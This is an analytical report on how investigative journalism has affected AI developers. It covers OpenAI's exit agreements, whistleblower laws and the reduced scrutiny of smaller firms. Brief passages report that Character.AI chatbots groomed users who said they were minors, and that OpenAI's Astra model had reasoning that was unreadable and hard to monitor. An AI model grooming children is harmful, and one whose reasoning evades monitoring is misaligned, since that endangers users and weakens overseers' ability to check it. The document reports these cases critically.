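It is less clear whether the improvement lasted. Meta can quietly rewrite its internal rules, as it did when it removed one, and their wording does not show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation with a teenager. Zuckerberg declined to testify, although Meta gave Hawley's subcommittee some documents. A researcher could test the chatbots by posing as a child of a stated age and repeating the same conversations every few months.

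### Did the exit agreements lead to whistleblower laws?

OpenAI's exit agreements are an obvious reason to protect AI staff who report dangers, and California has since passed a law that protects some of them. SB 53, which governs developers of the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It bars those companies from adopting any policy or contract that stops certain safety staff from warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

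Californian legislators had the idea for the ban on restrictive contracts before Kelsey Piper's first Vox article on OpenAI's agreements. Drafts of an earlier bill, SB 1047, protected AI whistleblowers in early 2024. The governor vetoed that bill and then convened an expert group. The findings at the start of the law cite the group's advice and do not mention OpenAI or its agreements. Piper's reporting gave supporters a vivid example and may have made the ban harder to oppose.

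The connection is stronger in Washington. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned Altman about OpenAI's contracts in 2024. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, complaining that too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up about wrongdoing. The bill would let staff report security failures, violations of federal law and serious dangers to the public without losing their jobs. No employment contract could make them give up that right, so the bill would override the kind of release that OpenAI used.

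The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Grassley and his allies would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by the other party, although the bill has had sponsors from both parties.

Neither measure would have helped much in the cases that reporters have since uncovered. Both protect people who talk to the authorities or their own managers, but not people who talk to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could not easily rely on them. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured at least 25. Even if the law had been in force in June 2025, it probably would not have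 protected an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the authorities about the attacker's account.

### How watchdogs and lawyers reuse the reporting

Some reporting has its effect later, when other people use it. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture. It drew on lawsuits, open letters, social media posts and press reports, and much of the material had already appeared in the media, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. The groups also called for reforms. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

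A collection like this is useful because few politicians or officials have time to read two years of articles. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is if several of the reports it cites rely on the same source.

OpenAI made its main concession in May, when it dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit. "The OpenAI Files" appeared a month later, so it could not have caused that decision. OpenAI was still deciding how much control the nonprofit would keep, and its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already well under way. The collection may have strengthened the officials' position in the remaining months of negotiation.

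Lawyers use exposés more directly. The law firm Edelson cited the Journal's story in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (Edelson, 2026), a page it published while inviting victims' families to get in touch. The page is good evidence that the story helped families see that they might have a claim, because few of them could have known about the account otherwise. The firm was looking for clients, though, so the page is poor evidence of what OpenAI did. If the suits survive OpenAI's motions, the families' lawyers can demand internal messages from June 2025. Some may become public and lead to further stories, as Sutskever's memo did in the Musk case.

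### Reports that changed little

The New Yorker's investigation of Altman drew on more documents than almost any other story about an AI lab and accused him of repeated deception, but it does not appear to have changed OpenAI's leadership. Altman was still chief executive when he spoke to *Fortune* in September 2026, five months after the article. Investors do not seem to have lost confidence either, since they reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion that November.

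OpenAI had promised the OpenAI Foundation a second director of its own six months before the New Yorker published its article, so the article did not prompt this planned change in oversight either.

Several things probably explain the lack of change. The Foundation could have replaced the company's directors, but the two boards had almost all the same members. Bret Taylor, the chairman, had helped commission the law firm's inquiry that preceded Altman's return to the board, so acting on the article would have meant reversing his own earlier decision. Three of the four directors who fired Altman in 2023 soon lost their seats. Sutskever's deposition, which was part of the evidence, had also been public for months by April.

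The trial in Musk's lawsuit began about three weeks after the article appeared and put many of the same accusations before a jury. If OpenAI had tightened its oversight that summer, it would have been hard to tell whether the article or the trial was responsible. The article may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see, such as influencing researchers' decisions about whether to take a job at OpenAI.

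In 2024, Jeremy Kahn showed that OpenAI had broken the spirit of its promise of computing power to its superalignment team, but OpenAI had already dissolved the team. It could have given the computing power to its remaining safety researchers, but this would have taken scarce chips away from its products. No politician had the authority to demand this, and the researchers had no contractual right to sue.

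Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information warned that the model's reasoning was unreadable. OpenAI could still have acted, but redesigning the model would have meant delaying the company's most important product of the year. The story may have made OpenAI more candid about how hard the model was to monitor, though it could have been planning to say so anyway.

The Journal's story about GPT-6.1 Astra later that month reported a decision that OpenAI had already made, though the headlines alone could easily mislead a reader about that. The story was valuable because it told the public how the model had behaved.

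In the cases where reporting worked, the company could fix the problem without giving up much, and someone with power over the company was paying attention. Meta lost nothing by deleting a few passages, and OpenAI could appoint a contact for the RCMP without delaying a product. Acting on the stories about Altman and Astra would have meant giving up OpenAI's leader or its schedule. Those stories may have been more important, so the number of changes that follow a report is a poor measure of its worth.

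### What research on other industries suggests

Economists have studied how much the press affects corporate conduct in general. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They took most of the cases from shareholder lawsuits, left out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, and searched news archives to find who first exposed each fraud.

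Among frauds that the companies did not disclose themselves, employees revealed 17%, the media 13%, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. No single group revealed most of the frauds. The results support the view that journalists are among the more important monitors of large companies, but they also show that journalists miss most of the frauds that others find.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Money seemed to make some employees more willing to come forward. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. OpenAI's old exit release required departing staff to give up any reward for helping a government investigation,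 and these figures make that clause look more serious.

The comparison with AI labs is loose. Dyck and colleagues could count only frauds that came to light, so nobody knows what share of all fraud the press uncovers. They also studied financial deception at listed companies, where analysts and investors who bet against the shares have a reason to look for it. A lab that neglects safety research may face no such investors, and reporters could matter more there because fewer other people are looking. It would also be hard to decide whom to credit in many AI cases, since the employee who leaks a contract and the reporter who publishes it are both necessary.

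*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022), examines how companies behave after a local newspaper closes. It covers violations of American law, such as pollution and workplace safety offences, at local facilities owned by listed companies. It compares facilities in areas that lost a newspaper with facilities elsewhere, before and after the closure.

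After a newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious.

The economists found no evidence that weak local economies explained their results, though a weak economy could both close a newspaper and lead factories to break rules. The true effect could be larger than their estimate because they could count only violations that regulators caught, and regulators sometimes get leads from the press.

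These findings suggest that reporting has an effect the four questions don't measure. Companies near a working newspaper seem to behave slightly better even when it publishes nothing about them, presumably because they know it might. Similarly, a lawyer at another AI lab may have removed a harsh clause from an exit agreement in 2024 after reading about OpenAI. The lab would have had no reason to announce the change, and reporters would have had nothing to write about.

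Still, the 1.1% does not apply to AI labs. A town that loses its newspaper may lose nearly all its local reporting, while another article about OpenAI only adds to the thousands already published. The study also relies on inspectors recording violations of existing laws. In June 2025, no Canadian rule required OpenAI to call the police, so a count of violations would not have included the decision the Journal exposed.

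## Are smaller developers watched less, and would a field of many firms be watched less still?

If companies behave slightly better when reporters are nearby, the developers that few reporters cover may behave worse. A smaller developer almost certainly faces fewer investigations than a leading lab does. It is less clear that smaller developers face fewer relative to their size or to the harm they could cause.

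### What the press writes about smaller developers

The table below is only an illustration, since there is no full count of exposés. It sorts news results by main subject, using one search per company that covered the middle and later months of 2026. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Mira Murati leads Thinking Machines Lab, and Mistral is a French developer.

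| Company | Results | Funding | Products or strategy | People | Exposés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 10, one of them unrelated | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral | 8, two of them Mistral's own pages | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are weak evidence that journalists neglect these companies. All three searches included the word "startup", which favours funding news, and there was no matching search for OpenAI. The searches also left out France's investigative outlets, which are the most likely to have examined Mistral. Even if one article in twenty about these companies were an exposé, a sample this small would have about a one-in-four chance of containing none.

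Much of the funding news repeats what a company has announced. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) and *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) both cover Safe Superintelligence's deal with the chip maker Nvidia. Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and *Mistral* (Rakt, 2026) reported the same round. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral as a standard-bearer of French innovation, according to *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (FrenchWeb, 2026). Reporters could usefully ask what each side gets from that relationship.

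Some of the coverage took more work, such as The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, for which a person with knowledge of the fundraising described talks that valued the company at $40 billion or more. It is an exposé on a broad definition, but it is about the company's valuation rather than its conduct. A Russian report on the same fundraising, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), mentions that a third of the team has left, some for Meta. When nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers left in 2024, reporters spent months asking why. Meta may simply have paid better, but losing a third of the team would justify an article of its own.

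Even news about Thinking Machines Lab can end up being about OpenAI. In June 2026, at her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati previewed a product and argued that AI has too few structural checks, but she also talked about Altman's firing, as Dina reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026).

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest of the three to investigate. It had no revenue and no plans to sell a product soon, it kept its research secret, and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Nvidia said it had examined the secret research closely before investing, an opportunity the public did not have. A month later, Globes could only speculate about what the company was building in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), although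 the company had raised $7 billion.

Smaller developers also publish less about themselves. Everything-PR sorted 15 AI companies into four groups by how regularly they disclose users, revenue and customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were in the top group. Mistral and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, were in the third, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, was in the last. The ranking is a trade publication's judgement and covers business figures rather than safety. But a reporter starting on Cohere has less to work from than one starting on OpenAI.

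Character.AI shows that a company can disclose almost nothing and still attract investigations. In late 2024 Futurism reported that the service hosted chatbots that groomed users who said they were underage. A mother in Florida had already sued the company over her teenage son's death. Reporters could test the chatbots themselves, and families had reasons to talk. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so reporters have no chatbots to test and no users' families to interview.

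### Who checked exit agreements elsewhere?

Exit agreements allow a fairer comparison than a news search, because a reporter can ask any company about them. Vox exposed OpenAI's terms in May 2024, but it was users of the forum LessWrong who put the same question to Anthropic that summer. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, wrote that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to promise never to mention them.

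Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since June 1, he said. He added that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

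These terms were much milder than OpenAI's. Employers usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who refused to sign might lose a few weeks' or months' pay rather than vested equity. Anthropic's terms were also ordinary. A month before the Vox report, the lawyer Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years, and urged employers to stop using them.

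Anthropic was less convincing about the secrecy. McCandlish had said that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their own agreement had explicitly forbidden it. When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He added that the company would still honour mutual agreements, the same exception OpenAI had made. Anthropic later released the former employee from the whole agreement.

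No newsroom is known to have published Anthropic's agreements or investigated them as Kelsey Piper investigated OpenAI's. Editors had some reason to skip the story, since the money at stake was small and the company had already backed down. But the public learned that Anthropic had used a secrecy clause, as OpenAI had, only because forum users kept asking.

No reporter or forum user is known to have examined the exit terms at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral or Cohere. One start-up founder in the LessWrong discussion had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. If those templates are typical, many small developers probably use such clauses without having decided to silence anyone, but the public would still hear less from their former staff.

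### Clearview AI and Civitai

Reporters have sometimes exposed companies that hardly anyone had heard of. In 2019 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times received a tip about Clearview AI, which claimed it could identify almost anyone from a photograph. According to *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023), the company was hard to contact and people who knew about it did not want to talk, so Hill set out to track down its executives. In January 2020 the Times reported that Clearview had copied billions of photographs from social media without asking the people in them, and was selling its app to police.

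Regulators in Europe and Australia have since fined the company (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In 2022 it settled a lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to deny businesses and private individuals access to its database. But police still used the database widely, Marketplace (2023) reported, and it had reached 30 billion faces, about ten times the number in Hill's first article. The exposé led to limits on who could buy the product, but it did not stop the company from growing.

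Civitai is a site where people share AI models that generate images. In 2023, 404 Media investigated a group of "previously unreported but popular websites", including Civitai, that people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its article *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* then revealed that the venture capital firm had invested in Civitai. On December 5, 404 Media published leaked messages from OctoML, the company whose software generated Civitai's images. OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

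The effects were unusually quick. On the day of the report, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and added a filter meant to keep children out of sexual images. Within days OctoML blocked all sexual images and then dropped Civitai as a customer, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. But the celebrity filter still let some names through, and by Saturday morning Civitai was telling users that it had found a possible replacement for OctoML and that sexual images "could be back as soon as tomorrow".

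The leak from OctoML suggests a way to investigate companies with few employees. Such companies rent computing power, take payments through other firms and depend on a handful of investors, and people at any of these partners may know what the company is doing. The partners can also force changes that the company would resist. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A payment processor would find it much harder to make demands of OpenAI.

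Clearview and Civitai are poor evidence of how often reporters catch small companies, because a company that nobody has exposed can't appear on a list of exceptions. But like Character.AI, both had products that people outside the company used and could describe, and that could harm the public in ways a general reader would immediately understand.

### Forty investigations, five labs or fifty firms

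Suppose that news organisations can afford 40 investigations of AI developers a year. If the industry consists of five labs that receive equal attention, each faces eight investigations a year, but if fifty equal firms replace them, each faces an average of 0.8. If the 40 investigations were spread at random, about 22 of the fifty firms would face none in a given year, while a lab in the group of five would almost always face at least one.

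A lab with 20% of all users would face eight investigations, and each of the fifty firms, with 2%, would face 0.8, so the number per user would be the same. The public would learn about as much as before about the industry, but much less about any one company.

The result changes if the assumptions do.

| Assumption | Investigations per firm each year |
|---|---|
| Five labs, equal attention | 8 |
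| Fifty firms, equal attention | 0.8 |
| Fifty firms, but the five most famous still receive 30 of the 40 | 6 for each famous firm, 0.2 for each of the others |
| Fifty firms, and the first investigation of a firm costs twice as much as a later one | About 0.45 |

The third row is probably closest to what would happen, because 50 developers would not stay equally famous for long. Each of the 45 obscure firms could then expect one investigation every four or five years. Attention can still shift quickly, as it did in 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot had 19% of CARMA's product coverage. But DeepSeek was already famous when most of that coverage appeared, so a similar shift would not help readers learn about a firm that stayed obscure.

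The last row includes the extra cost of a reporter's first story about a company. With five labs, newsrooms pay that extra cost five times, and the year's work costs as much as 45 ordinary investigations. If each investigation covered a new firm, the same money would buy only about 22, so the number of investigations would fall by almost half. Newsrooms could save money by returning to firms they already know, but that would concentrate attention on those firms again.

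### Fewer sources, but perhaps freer ones

Splitting up the industry would also spread sources across more firms. Suppose that one employee in a hundred is willing to talk to a reporter, and that each decides independently. OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board fired Altman, so a reporter could expect seven or eight sources and would almost certainly have at least two. If the same people worked at ten firms of 77, there would still be seven or eight sources in total, but each firm would have only about an 18% chance of having at least two, the number a reporter would normally want before publishing an allegation. For a company of 33 people, the chance would be about 4%.

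A source is also easier to identify at a very small company. If five people attended a meeting, the chief executive can guess who described it. Leaking a document carries the same risk.

On the other hand, people may talk more freely when they have more places to work. In an industry of five labs, an engineer who angers one employer may worry about being shut out of a large share of the best jobs. One hostile employer matters less when there are fifty firms. If this made people two and a half times as willing to talk, each 77-person firm would have about a 58% chance of having two sources, up from 18% but still well below the near certainty at a single large company.

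There is some evidence for this effect. Leike quickly found a job at Anthropic after criticising OpenAI, and Murati runs her own company. But both were unusually sought after, so their cases are weak evidence about ordinary engineers. Employers are also less independent of each other than their number suggests. Nvidia, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, and a founder who hopes to raise money from the same investors as everyone else has reason to be discreet.

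More start-ups would probably also mean more people with a financial reason to stay silent. Shares in a small private company may be harder to sell than shares in OpenAI, and may become worthless if an exposé scares off the next investor. That could discourage even staff whose contracts let them speak.

### Does exposing one firm change the others?

A small number of investigations could be enough if other companies learned from them. The best example is Anthropic, which began removing its non-disparagement terms ten days after Piper's second article on OpenAI. The timing strongly suggests that the article influenced the decision, though McCandlish said the reason was that the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. Anthropic made the change quietly, and other companies may have done the same.

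Exposing Civitai also moved part of the problem to another company. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai banned models depicting real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger host. The models were probably harder to find there than on a site devoted to image generation, so the ban may still have done some good. But Hugging Face evidently hadn't learned enough from Civitai's troubles to keep the models out.

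In the Times report on the facial recognition company Clearview, quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, the privacy professor Al Gidari predicted "many more of these companies" because "there is no monopoly on math". The law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued in the same article that only a ban would stop the abuse. If they were right, exposing such companies one at a time would not stop it.

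Anthropic could delete a contract clause without losing any customers, and its staff had just read about the same clause at a competitor. Clearview's business was the practice that reporters had exposed. Both exposed companies and their rivals are therefore most likely to change if they can fix the fault without losing much business and have a reputation to protect. A field of fifty firms would include many with little reputation to lose.

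In the worked example, if every investigation led all the other firms to correct the same fault, all 40 investigations would affect each firm, whether there were five firms or fifty. If investigations affected only their targets, each firm would be affected by an average of eight investigations in a field of five firms, and 0.8 in a field of fifty. The Anthropic and Civitai cases suggest that the actual effect is somewhere in between and depends on the type of fault.

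### Should reporters concentrate on the most capable models?

Equal scrutiny of every developer would be wasteful if most of the danger came from a few. Some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to build a biological weapon, depend on how capable the model is. A reporter worried about these risks should spend more time on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than on forty companies with less capable models. Thinking Machines Lab admitted that its first model, Inkling, was not the best available, as Constantin reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). Someone who has examined the strongest models may already have seen most of what Inkling can do.

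Inkling is an open-weight model, though, so anyone can download and modify it, and the company built it for other firms to adapt. OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT if it finds a dangerous fault, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Reporters therefore have more reason to ask about safety testing before an open-weight model is released, even if it is some way behind the leaders.

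Current capability is also a poor guide to which company will matter next. Safe Superintelligence says its only aim is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that the Nvidia deal will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. If it succeeds, it could go from no product to one of the world's strongest models before the public learns how it tests for danger. This supports concentrating scrutiny on a few companies, but choosing them by fame or number of users would be a mistake.

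Other harms have little to do with capability. Civitai's users did not need an especially advanced model to make sexual images of real people, and Clearview threatened privacy with a model that was good only at matching faces. For harms like these, reporters should consider how many people a product affects and how badly. Newsrooms should probably concentrate on the leading labs and the best-funded newcomers for the gravest risks, and keep some reporters free to follow tips about companies that nobody is watching.

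### What data would decide the matter?

A count of exposés that recorded each company's staff, users and computing power would show whether small developers are watched less relative to their size. It would need to cover several years, since a company that averages 0.2 investigations a year could easily have none in three. If exposés rose in proportion to staff, a likely explanation would be that small developers have fewer potential sources. If exposés rose much faster than staff or users, newsrooms' preference for famous companies would be a more likely explanation.

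That count would miss faults that nobody had looked for, so researchers would also need to inspect some companies at random. Exit agreements would be an easy place to start. A newsroom could pick thirty smaller developers at random from a list, contact several former employees of each and ask to see the terms. If five of the thirty threatened vested equity, the case for watching small firms more closely would be strong. If none did, OpenAI's contract would look more like an exception, although with thirty firms the true share could still be as high as 10%.

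Dated versions of the same contracts would show whether an exposé of one firm changes how others behave. If many developers dropped their non-disparagement clauses in the summer of 2024, after years without a change, Piper's articles probably influenced companies well beyond OpenAI. If only Anthropic and a few other well-known companies did so, a field of fifty mostly obscure firms would need far more reporters than cover the industry now.
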